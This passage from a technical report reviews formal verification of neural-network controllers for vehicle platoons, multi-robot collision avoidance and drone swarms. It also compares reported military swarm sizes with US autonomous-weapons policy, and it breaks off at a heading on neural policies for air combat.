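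The networks also only had to satisfy the invariance condition. A network that must also follow a route or change formation could be harder to train this way, and the platoon experiment doesn't test how much harder. The condition can be overly strict even for one vehicle. On a model of a Segway, Harapanahalli and Coogan's method took 150 s, compared with 2,758 s for an older method, but certified a region with only about a hundredth of the volume.

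Another limitation is that the experiments model the networks as acting continuously rather than updating at intervals. This difference can change the verification result, as in the competition's pendulum benchmark, so applying the 28-vehicle result to a controller that updates ten times a second would require an additional argument.

### From three vehicles to 300

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, report results for a platoon of 300 vehicles, although no tool analysed all 300. They trained and verified controllers for three vehicles behind a leader in 2,223 s and for six in 7,207 s, but runs with 30 and 300 vehicles timed out. They then reused the three-vehicle controllers and proof for the longer platoons, arguing that these have the same structure. This took no extra training or verification time.

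The theorem for reusing the proof doesn't cover a longer platoon. It requires each vehicle in the new platoon to correspond to a different vehicle in the verified one, which is impossible if the new platoon has more vehicles. As written, the theorem can't extend a proof for three vehicles to 300, though it would allow a proof for 300 to be applied to three. The 300-vehicle claim could still be true, but proving it requires a different argument.

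An earlier paper from the same group, *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), contains part of such an argument. Each vehicle has a score that is zero when it is at rest in its proper place and positive otherwise. A vehicle's next score must be no higher than a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' current scores, plus an allowance for outside disturbances. The weights must add up to less than 1.

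Suppose they add up to 0.9 and there are no disturbances. If no vehicle's score is above 10 now, none can be above 9 after one step or above 8.1 after two. This is true for three vehicles or 300, because the calculation doesn't use the length of the platoon. If all the vehicles in the middle of the line have the same equations, network and arrangement of neighbours, checking one is enough for all of them. The vehicles at the ends need their own checks.

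This proves a form of string stability, which means that disturbances don't grow as they pass from vehicle to vehicle. Without it, a car that brakes gently can cause cars farther back to brake harder and harder. String stability limits how far vehicles can deviate, but it rules out collisions only if that limit is small enough compared with the gaps between them.

In *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026) also give conditions for string stability that don't depend on the length of the platoon. A conventional controller drives each car, and a neural network adds a correction. They adjust the network's weights to limit its gain, which is the largest ratio of its output to its input when each is measured by the square root of its sum of squares over time. The car with its conventional controller also has a gain.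 If the product of the two gains is less than 1, disturbances can't keep growing as they circulate between car and network. With gains of 4 and 0.2, for example, each trip around the loop leaves at most 80% of the disturbance.

This approach doesn't compute reachable sets, so its guarantee has no time limit and the bounds can't loosen from step to step. However, it limits the total error over all time, which doesn't directly give the smallest gap between two cars at any particular moment. Delgado and colleagues also assume that the car carries out every command exactly, so their guarantee doesn't apply when a command exceeds what the engine or brakes can deliver, as could easily happen in an emergency stop.

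### Fixed and changing neighbours

The platoon experiments show that verification tools can handle many agents when each reacts to only a few others and those others never change. Swarms may not meet either condition. In a platoon, each network receives the states of vehicles fixed in advance, and a line of 50 cars has only 49 gaps to check, instead of 1,225 pairs.

Verification could take much more computation if a drone's neighbours change, as in the earlier example of ten drones that each react to their nearest three neighbours. If each drone has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, the method from Gates and colleagues would need 12 semidefinite programs per drone at each control step with fixed neighbours, two for each variable. But a drone has 84 possible sets of neighbours. If the bounds on the drones' positions were too wide to rule any of them out, the tool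 would need 12 × 84 = 1,008 programs per drone. Each program would also cover 24 state variables instead of the six in the platoon. The tool would then have to merge the 84 results, which would loosen the bounds, or follow each one separately.

Uncertainty could also spread much faster among drones than in the one-way platoon, where a car's state after two steps depends on at most two other cars. If each drone reacts to three others, a drone's state after two steps could depend on the entire ten-drone group. Decomposition would still keep each program smaller than a joint one, but it would no longer isolate a drone from uncertainty elsewhere in the group.

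The 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues includes a theory for changing neighbours, in which each robot reacts to a limited number of the nearest robots within its sensing range. Each robot has a safety score that depends on its own state and those of its current neighbours, and the robot is safe while the score is at least zero. When one neighbour replaces another, the score can jump. The safety proof uses only the score's rate of change, so it doesn't rule out a jump from positive to negative. Zhou and colleagues simulated a team of four robots under this theory, but they used only platoons, where the vehicles stay in the same order, to test how verification time grows.

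## Collision-avoidance experiments with several vehicles

Vehicles in a platoon stay in line, so each one mainly has to keep its distance from the next. Drones in open space can pass each other on the left or the right, and each may change course in response to the other. This behavior is hard to verify with tools that compute everywhere a vehicle could go, especially when the controllers are good at avoiding collisions.

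### Passing on either side

Suppose a robot drives east towards a stationary robot 5 m away. It starts up to 0.1 m north or south of the east-west line through the stationary robot, and its neural network steers it around the closer side. When it draws level, it is 2 m north or 2 m south of the stationary robot.

Most tools store convex sets, such as boxes, zonotopes and star sets, which have no dents or gaps. Any convex set that contains both the northern and the southern position also contains every point between them, including the second robot's position. The tool therefore returns "unknown", however precisely it has computed the two routes.

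In one example from *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) combined two robots, one of them stationary, into one system, as Gates and colleagues did for platoons. No simulated run hit the stationary robot, but the forward reachable sets overlapped it.

Splitting the initial set would help, because robots that start in a small enough piece all pass on the same side. But a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so robots that start just either side of the dividing line get almost the same command at first. The pieces near that line would have to be very small. If both robots move, the position of the line depends on both their states, so the tool has more variables to split.

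### Working backwards from a collision

Dong and colleagues' tool, ReBAR (short for relative backward reachability), starts from a collision and computes the positions that could lead to it one control step later. A tool could do this on an ordinary map if the obstacle were a wall, but another robot can be anywhere, so the dangerous positions would cover the whole map. ReBAR therefore uses relative coordinates, the position of one robot minus the position of the other, which puts every collision close to zero.

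In a simple example, two robots move on a line and collide if the gap d between them is between −1 and 1. At every step, each robot's network moves it away from the other by a quarter of the gap, so the next gap is 1.5d. A collision at the next step would require a gap between −0.67 and 0.67 now, which is already a collision. This proves that robots that start outside the collision range never collide, over any number of steps.

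If each robot moves a tenth of the gap towards the other, a gap of d shrinks to 0.8d, so any gap up to 1.25 leads to a collision at the next step. The proof fails because gaps between 1 and 1.25 are dangerous even though the robots haven't touched yet. ReBAR can repeat the calculation with the larger range as its new target, which raises the upper limit to 1.56 for two steps and 3.05 for five.

This range depends on what the networks do. If each robot could move up to one unit per step in either direction, then for any gap up to 3, some pair of commands would cause a collision. A tool that ignored the networks would therefore have to classify all those gaps as dangerous.

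In two dimensions the dangerous set can have a complicated shape, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon. For each side of the polygon, it considers all the states from which the robots collide at the next step and finds how far they extend in that side's direction. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input x between −4 and 4 and output y becomes four inequalities:

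y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 4δ, y ≤ x + 4(1 − δ)

Here δ must be either 0, which forces y to be zero, or 1, which forces y to equal x. The program needs one δ for every neuron that could be on or off, so two networks of 40 neurons each can need 80. The method requires linear plants, but it loses no precision on the networks apart from numerical tolerances, and the polygon is the only approximation.

If the polygon lies inside the collision zone, the pair is safe as long as the robots stay within the range of states that the program covers. If it doesn't, the robots can still use the polygon while moving. A small linear program, which doesn't include the neural network, checks whether their estimated positions could lie in the polygon. If the positions can't lie there, no collision is possible at the next step.

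Both guarantees apply only at the control steps. In the experiments below, the collision zone is a square from −1 to 1 in each direction, and each robot has a radius of 0.5. The relative position could move from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1) in one step, and both points are outside the square. If the robots move in straight lines, their centres are 0.78 apart halfway through that step, so they overlap.

### From one pair to many

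For larger groups, Dong and colleagues use ReBAR-MA, which runs ReBAR on every pair of agents. They prove that the whole group is safe if every pair's polygon lies inside that pair's collision zone. If no pair is colliding now, then no pair is inside its polygon, so no pair collides at the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step.

A proof that two agents won't collide covers every case in which one swerves away from a third and towards the other, because each network receives the states of all the agents and the program for one pair lets the other agents be anywhere. However, the solver also has to allow for arrangements that never occur, such as a third agent on top of the first. This can enlarge the polygon until the proof fails, and the risk grows with the size of the group.

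### Two agents that try to avoid each other

Dong and colleagues tested ReBAR on two agents whose networks imitate reciprocal velocity obstacles, an established rule for robots that share the work of avoiding each other. They trained the networks on a million examples from a 10-by-10 area. The agents' goals are at (9, 5) and (5, 9), and each agent's position measurements can be wrong by up to 0.5 in each direction.

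ReBAR computed the polygon in about 11 seconds on a desktop computer. The polygon extended beyond the collision zone, which indicated danger when agent 2 was to the lower right of agent 1. From there the two have to cross paths, because agent 2's goal is to the upper left of agent 1's. The networks had matched the rule with a mean squared error of only 0.001, but a low average error doesn't rule out collisions from particular states.

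Dong and colleagues compared the polygon with two million simulated cases, and every state that led to a simulated collision lay inside it. They add that the polygon identifies unsafe cases that the simulations missed. Some of the other states inside it may be unsafe, but because the polygon is an over-approximation, it can also include safe ones.

The check during movement took 1.4 milliseconds on average. In one test, agent 1 was at x between 4 and 6 and y between 4.5 and 5.5. Agent 2 was to its right and slightly lower, at x between 7.5 and 9 and y between 3.5 and 4.5. ReBAR warned of a possible collision, and simulations confirmed it. In another test, with agent 2 to the upper left of agent 1, ReBAR ruled out a collision.

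They also computed polygons for up to five steps before a collision. A version whose networks control acceleration instead of velocity took slightly less time, 9.7 seconds. The paper describes only one system as proved safe from every non-colliding start. That system includes the stationary robot, so it has just one moving agent.

### Ten agents that don't

The ten-agent result comes from a separate experiment using networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The experiment measures how computing time changes as the group grows. The networks imitate the steering policy from the stationary-robot example, and Dong and colleagues did not train the agents to avoid each other. ReBAR-MA computed the polygons and marked regions where collisions could happen, but it did not prove that the ten agents were safe.

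The last column here multiplies the average time per pair by the number of pairs, as if one computer worked through them in sequence:

| Agents | Pairs | Time per pair | All pairs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 s | 3.4 min |
| 5 | 10 | 202 s | 34 min |
| 8 | 28 | 251 s | 2 h |
| 10 | 45 | 322 s | 4 h |

A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs. If each pair still took 322 seconds, the sequence would take about 18 days. That is probably an underestimate, because the time per pair rose by 60% between two agents and ten. If the time per pair kept rising by 15 seconds for each extra agent, the sequence would take about 96 days for 100 agents.

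The pairs don't depend on each other, so 4,950 processors could finish in under half an hour even at the higher figure. If all the agents had the same equations and ran copies of one network that treated its neighbours interchangeably, the 4,950 problems would be identical and a developer would only have to solve one. Computing time may therefore be less of an obstacle for this method than finding a polygon that fits inside the collision zone. However, networks trained to respond to nine neighbours would probably be larger and react more sharply than the ones in this test, and it is hard to tell from these timings how difficult they would be to verify.

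### VenMAS: two aircraft with their own networks

VenMAS, the Imperial College London tool that entered the 2020 competition, also uses mixed-integer programs, but it follows the agents forwards in time. It represents their states exactly instead of enclosing them in one convex set, so it has no special difficulty when an agent can pass on either side. Longer time spans are harder to verify because each further step adds another copy of each network to the problem.

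The approach began with a single agent. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on "shallow bugs", failures that occur within a few steps of the start, because the verification problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps.

The same group extended the method to several agents in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020). They tested it on two aircraft that each have a neural collision-avoidance system, whereas in the competition's version only one aircraft does. Each aircraft again has nine networks, but each network has 315 neurons (seven layers of 45) instead of 100. The networks also take a fourth input, the other aircraft's climb rate.

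The encounter starts 25 seconds before the aircraft would meet, when they are less than 100 feet apart vertically. One is descending at 5 feet per second and the other is climbing at the same rate. Their vertical separation can vary by 2 feet either way, and everything else is exact. If each pilot can choose between two accelerations each second, there are four combinations per second and 1,024 over five seconds.

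The question is whether the first pilot can get the aircraft more than 100 feet apart after a given number of one-second steps, whatever the other pilot does. This is weaker than requiring every choice by the first pilot to be safe. The table gives the time VenMAS took to answer yes or no when it put the whole question into one program:

| Second aircraft's starting position | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
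|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ft below | 0.04 s | 0.5 s | 303 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| 10 ft above | 0.08 s | 4.2 s | 994 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| 50 ft above | 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 0.7 s | 3.2 s | 9.6 s |
| 90 ft above | 0.04 s | 0.2 s | 0.9 s | 3.4 s | 9.2 s |

The aircraft that start 50 or 90 feet apart are already separating, which may be why those cases are easy. For the aircraft that starts 30 feet below, dividing the question into many smaller programs cut the three-step time to 59 seconds. But no version of VenMAS finished the four-step check within an hour for either of the two closest starting positions.

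Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the method works for small systems but has difficulty scaling. Each step adds more nonlinear terms, and the pilots' choices multiply the number of possible futures. Even the five-step cases cover only a fifth of the time before the aircraft would meet.

### Four agents with memory

The networks described so far respond only to their current input. A recurrent network also uses information from earlier steps, which could help a drone keep track of a neighbour that has gone out of view. The verification tool must then account for both each vehicle's state and each network's memory.

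Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verified recurrent agents in Simple Spread, a simulated task in which agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. They tried two and four agents, for up to nine steps. Each agent's network has two recurrent layers of only eight neurons and receives the positions of all the agents and landmarks, which makes 8 inputs for two agents and 16 for four. The initial set is large, since every agent can start anywhere in a square that contains all the landmarks.

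Computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The properties concern whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, or keeps returning to one. They have little to do with collisions, although avoiding collisions is part of the task.

Hosseini and colleagues' method is much faster than earlier ones on a single agent. For a simulated lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, an older exact method took more than two hours to check five steps. Theirs took less than a minute for five steps and less than ten minutes for ten. They also proved that a small recurrent network keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely, but their experiments with several agents all cover a limited number of steps.

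### Any number of agents, if nobody counts them

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) reduces questions about any number of identical agents to questions about a limited number, which seems well suited to swarms. The agents use neural networks to interpret their surroundings and ordinary programmed rules to act.

The reduction relies on a strong restriction: an agent's next state can depend on which actions the group has just taken, but not on who took them or how many agents did. The test case is a game in which a colony needs at least one guard. An agent that guards loses some health, and if nobody guards, everyone loses health. One guard protects the colony as well as ten do, so the exact number of agents matters less.

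The reduction doesn't directly show that drones stay apart, because whether two drones collide depends on where those particular drones are, and ten drones in a small space are more dangerous than two. It might still help with questions about roles, such as whether some drone in a swarm always keeps watch.

### Verse: seven cars without neural controllers

Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) report in *Verse* that their tool, also called Verse, verified a seven-car scenario in 90 seconds on a laptop. The scenario contains no neural controller, although this headline figure could easily be mistaken for a multi-agent neural result. Each car has four state variables. A conventional steering formula keeps it in its lane, and programmed rules determine when it changes lane.

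Verse does have some smaller cases in which a neural network steers each drone along a track. With two drones, Verse took 5.7 seconds to verify that they stay at least 1 m apart. With three, it took 12 seconds and reported that one drone could enter a forbidden region while avoiding another, though the drones kept their distance from each other.

These networks don't respond to other drones. Programmed rules make one drone switch tracks when another is ahead, and the others fly on without reacting. Li and colleagues state that Verse can't represent agents whose continuous motion depends on each other, such as a platoon controller whose equations include a neighbour's position. Verse therefore presumably can't represent most networks trained to avoid neighbours.

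The evidence for the drones is also weaker than a mixed-integer proof. Verse computed these sets with DryVR, which uses simulated runs to estimate how far apart nearby trajectories can drift, and the sets are only as reliable as that estimate.

Verse's main advantage is in handling vehicles' decisions, because it explores only the combinations that can occur. In a line of four vehicles, each can be cruising, braking or stopped, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Verse explored 11 of them in 21.5 seconds, while JuliaReach needed a model containing all 81 and took 447 seconds.

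But Verse lost precision with every vehicle. Li and colleagues know from the equations that the smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 m:

| Vehicles | Gap proved by Verse | Gap proved by JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 m | 11.9 m |
| 3 | 7.7 m | 11.9 m |
| 4 | 4.3 m | 12.0 m |

Verse stores a separate box for each vehicle, so the uncertainty about when one vehicle brakes adds to the uncertainty about the next. Each extra vehicle reduces the gap that Verse can prove by about 3.4 m. If that continued, the proved gap for five vehicles would be about 0.8 m, less than the 1 m that the test requires. The proof would then fail even though the vehicles never come within 11 m of each other. This would happen long before computing time became a problem, even without neural networks controlling the vehicles.

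### Eight drones outdoors

Garg and colleagues compare four ways of making learned controllers safe. They credit only shielding with guarantees that hold in practice as well as in theory. A shield is a separate check that overrides a controller's commands when they would be unsafe.

In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) ran a check of this sort on eight real quadrotors. They also surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1%, or about three papers, reported flying more than three drones outdoors.

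Every half second, each drone computes a box that should contain all the positions and velocities it could reach in the next 4 seconds. It broadcasts the box to the others, and if two boxes overlap, the drones brake and hover. The check doesn't use a neural network. A small onboard computer calculates the box from the drone's estimated position and velocity in about 5 milliseconds.

The tests consisted of 140 vehicle flights, including six flights with all eight drones. To force a collision, the ground station ordered the drones to fly to the same point at the same altitude. The system detected all 140 attempts, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened.

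A full check took 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, of which broadcasting took 300 to 500. The radios lost about 40% of the messages. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five messages gets through 99% of the time, since 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. This assumes that losses are independent, but a few seconds of interference could block all five messages. In the second round of tests, the slowest broadcasts took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds, depending on the drone. A box that arrives after 2.8 seconds has only 1.2 seconds of its look-ahead left.

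The motion model is also very simple and assumes that a drone keeps its current velocity, with an allowance for measurement error. A drone that turns or accelerates hard could leave its box well before the 4 seconds end, so the system depends on frequent new boxes. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than a proof that accounts for everything the controller might do.

The check should also work on a neural-controlled drone, because it does not depend on how the drone computes its commands. Like other run-time monitoring, it gives no guarantee before take-off. A swarm that has to keep braking may also be safe but unable to do its job.

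Phillips and colleagues estimate from timings in the first round of tests that the onboard computer could keep up with 3,968 drones. Collision checks took longer in the second round, and the same formula with those times gives about 630. The researchers expect the radio network to fail well before the computer does, as more drones compete to broadcast on the same channel.

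## Swarm sizes that armed forces have fielded, tested or asked for

A published swarm size may be the number of drones that took off together, that react to each other, that one operator can direct, or that an army plans to buy. For verification, only drones that react to each other have to be analysed together.

### One operator per drone in combat

The largest wartime figure comes from Ukraine, which sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). But Ukrainian troops fly them one at a time, so the figure measures supply rather than swarm size.

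Each US military drone also needs at least one trained person to steer it remotely during all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* describes true military swarming as "largely unproven in combat". TechRadar is a consumer technology site, which makes it a weak source for this claim, and "largely" allows for small or unreported cases.

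### OFFSET, the best-documented large test

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called OFFSET from 2017 to 2021 that aimed to give small infantry units large teams of air and ground robots for use in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives a total of more than 300 vehicles for the last test, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

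That total combines the fleets of two contractors, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman. C4ISRNet's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, while a Northrop operator controlled 174 vehicles. The physical vehicles add up to 304, which matches DARPA's figure, but no one person controlled more than 174. Those 174 comprised 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023).

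Raytheon's team had planned for at least 250 vehicles. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, report that its whole fleet had 139 drones and 44 ground robots, or 183 vehicles. These were commercial machines costing at most $3,900 each.

The vehicles did coordinate to some extent. Brown and Adams describe how the Raytheon swarm surveyed a building:

1. The operator chose the task from a library of tactics, or started a mission plan that already contained it.
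2. Software assigned five suitable drones that were close to the building, four to inspect the sides and one to inspect the roof.
3. Each drone climbed to a random altitude between 25 and 50 m and planned its own route, using an algorithm that connects randomly chosen points until it finds a clear path.
4. If another vehicle blocked the way, the drone hovered and planned again.

The five drones shared a job, but in flight they seem to have interacted mainly by avoiding each other. Northrop's vehicles could bid for tasks, and they used standard software to plan routes and avoid obstacles. Neither team's navigation, as the two papers describe it, relied on a learned policy, so the figures of 130 and 174 are not counts of neural-controlled agents.

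Raytheon's vehicles sent their positions to a central base station, which relayed them to the others, while Northrop's could pass messages directly to each other. Taranta and colleagues note that relaying positions through the station raised the risk of collisions, because two drones flying side by side could exchange positions only if both had a working link to it.

The GPS position of a Raytheon vehicle could be off by up to 5 m. Two drones that appear 10 m apart on GPS could therefore be touching, and a proof about this swarm would have to account for that error.

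Operations lasted up to 3.5 hours, but a Raytheon drone could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on one battery, so keeping one drone's place filled for 3.5 hours would take 11 to 21 flights. Drones with low batteries could hand their tasks to others, but the term "one operator" doesn't include the people in the launch zone who had to change the batteries by hand.

### What a one-operator figure measures

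Taranta and colleagues discuss a formula for how many robots one person can manage, known as fan-out. If a robot can work for time N without attention and each new instruction takes time I, then

fan-out = (N + I) / I

Suppose an instruction takes five seconds. If the operator instructs 174 vehicles individually, each has to work alone for 173 × 5 = 865 seconds, or about 14 minutes, between instructions. If the operator instructs teams of five instead, there are 35 teams, and each has to work alone for just under three minutes.

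Group commands were central to OFFSET. Shane Clark of Raytheon BBN says in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals". But the fan-out formula doesn't require the robots to react to each other. An operator could reach a fan-out of 174 by sending 174 drones to separate places and leaving them there. A high fan-out therefore shows that the drones need little supervision, but not that they coordinate closely.

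### Other demonstrations

Some earlier American tests were smaller or more tightly scripted. Taranta and colleagues cite a 2016 paper in which two people controlled 50 drones at once, and treat that work as OFFSET's direct predecessor. Defense One describes two US Navy projects, one in which about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres and another, called LOCUST, in which the drones' manoeuvres were choreographed.

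A launcher's capacity can also be a misleading guide to swarm size. At the last OFFSET test, Sentien Robotics showed a "drone carrier" system that, according to DARPA, can automatically launch, recover and recharge up to 80 drones. Taranta and colleagues worked with a version that had two landing pads on a trailer roof, and they considered it better suited to keeping a few drones in the air for a long time than to launching many at once.

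*Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a much smaller group, shown in a video released in Sweden in January 2025. Ten quadcopters take off in formation and send back footage from above a forest. This doesn't show whether the drones react to each other, because drones following preset routes could fly the same formation.

China has demonstrated a truck-launched system called Atlas, made up of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports that state television showed the system's full operating process for the first time in March 2026. The article also quotes a research institute of the Chinese electronics group CETC, which warned that the spectacle of "hundreds of drones flying together" does not prove that a swarm is effective in combat.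 The institute would judge a swarm on five capabilities, including survivability, awareness of its surroundings, and planning. It describes China as moving from small demonstrations towards large-scale use.

European and Israeli companies are also developing ways for one operator to control several drones. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company has begun flight trials of a system called SwarmMaster. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports a similar demonstration by the Israeli manufacturer, based on the company's own account.

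### Purchases and plans

Pentagon programmes have also set targets for the number of drones to buy. Replicator sought thousands of small, highly autonomous drones but missed an important delivery goal in August 2025, according to Defense One. The newer Drone Dominance Program holds competitions between manufacturers. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that after the second competition, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Both figures are purchase totals rather than swarm sizes, since an army could issue all 60,000 drones to individual operators.

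The Pentagon is also paying for software to control drones as a group. In January, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a fleet. The announcement doesn't say how many vehicles the software must handle. Neither does Newsroom America's November update, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which says the results will become public when the challenge ends.

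The orchestrator could add a learned component to a swarm even if no neural network steers the vehicles. Breaking Defense describes the orchestrator as an AI intermediary that translates plain English into detailed commands for the machines. A proof that the drones won't collide wouldn't show that this software had translated the order correctly.

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the largest organisational plan, an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. The mission statement it quotes calls for "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" but doesn't give a swarm size either.

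OFFSET still has the clearest published goal. The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* describes technology that could let one service member operate hundreds of drones at once.

| Date | Country and programme | Number | What the number counts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | US, OFFSET's predecessor | 50 | Drones that two people controlled | Demonstration |
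| Nov 2021 | US, OFFSET (Northrop) | 174 | Air and ground vehicles that one person controlled | Demonstration |
| Nov 2021 | US, OFFSET (Raytheon) | 130 | Physical vehicles that one person controlled, besides 30 simulated ones | Demonstration |
| Nov 2021 | US, OFFSET | Hundreds | Drones that one person might operate in future | Stated ambition |
| Jan 2025 | Sweden | 10 | Drones in a formation | Demonstration |
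| 2025 | Ukraine | Over 1 million | Drones sent to the front, flown one at a time | Use in combat |
| Aug 2025 | US, Replicator | Thousands | Drones sought, with a delivery goal missed | Procurement |
| Jan 2026 | US, Orchestrator challenge | None stated | Mixed fleet under one operator | Procurement |
| Mar 2026 | China, Atlas | None found | Truck-launched drones | Demonstration |
| Sept 2026 | US, Drone Dominance | About 60,000 | Drones to buy | Procurement |
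| Oct 2027 | US, Autonomous Warfare Command | None stated | All military drone efforts | Stated ambition |

The table covers mainly the United States and has no entries for Russia, Britain, India or Turkey, so 174 may not be the largest group that one person has controlled. But it is far more than the eight drones that Phillips and colleagues flew outdoors to test collision avoidance.

### What evidence US policy requires

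The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

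The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, however autonomous they are. It wouldn't cover a swarm that only surveys buildings, even if neural networks steered every drone.

The directive requires armed systems to go through "rigorous" verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Neither term implies mathematical proof. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against enemies who adapt, and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". It doesn't mention swarms, but the last requirement is especially relevant to them because drones that work well alone may interfere with each other.

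Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some weapons that defend bases or vehicles under an operator's supervision. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. This disagreement could affect which swarms need the extra approval.

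Officials can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists an enacted provision on notification of such waivers, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The directive doesn't mention formal proof, but nothing in it prevents a developer from submitting a proof as evidence. It also makes the under secretary for research responsible for setting priorities that include new verification methods.

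The required standard is "sufficient confidence", with no number attached. If the military wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one swarm mission in 1,000 ends in a serious failure, it would need to run about 3,000 independent missions with no such failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 3.5 hours each, these missions would take 10,500 hours, or more than 14 months of continuous operation. By comparison, OFFSET held six field experiments in four years.

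Simulation could reduce the amount of flying, and the directive encourages it for checking software changes. But Taranta and colleagues found it hard to simulate a large swarm in detail. Northrop's detailed simulator ran the same software as the real robots, but one computer could simulate only about ten vehicles. At that rate, 174 vehicles would need about 18 computers. The simulator also left out physical forces and drew each vehicle as a simple block.

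A second, simpler simulator handled more than 100 vehicles on one computer, but it only imitated the results of the robots' software, so it couldn't reveal a fault in their actual navigation code. Northrop built both simulators to develop tactics, not to certify weapons. Eighteen computers is a modest number for a defence ministry, so these limits reflect one team's resources more than the limits of simulation itself.

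Even a formal proof might not address the Department of Defense's main concern, which is preventing "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to attack. Closed-loop tools can prove that a modelled drone stays out of a forbidden area or away from another drone. But whether it attacks the right vehicle depends largely on how it interprets its sensor data, which is much harder to define as a set of unsafe states.

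Retraining creates another difficulty, because every retrained network would need a new proof. The directive calls for tests showing that developers can quickly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms on new data, and changes after initial operational testing need appropriate verification and testing. Where the tools work well, retraining could favour proof over testing, since CORA's quadrotor proof took less than a minute once its developers had tuned the tool.

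### Proposed changes to the law

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law and add criteria for verification, validation and testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets.

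The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's stated purposes include requirements for the "review and verification" of autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With less money, the office might welcome evidence from formal proofs, but it would also be less able to check whether the equations behind a proof match the real drone.

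The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For swarms, this record could show how often drones come too close to each other in real operations, and whether the developers had tested or modelled the conditions in which this happened.

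## The neural policies proposed for military swarms

The OFFSET swarms seem to have navigated without learned policies, so information about neural-controlled groups comes mainly from research papers. Most of these use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several simulated vehicles learn by trial and error at the same time. Some of the researchers work for defence institutions or receive defence funding.

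### Air combat and interception

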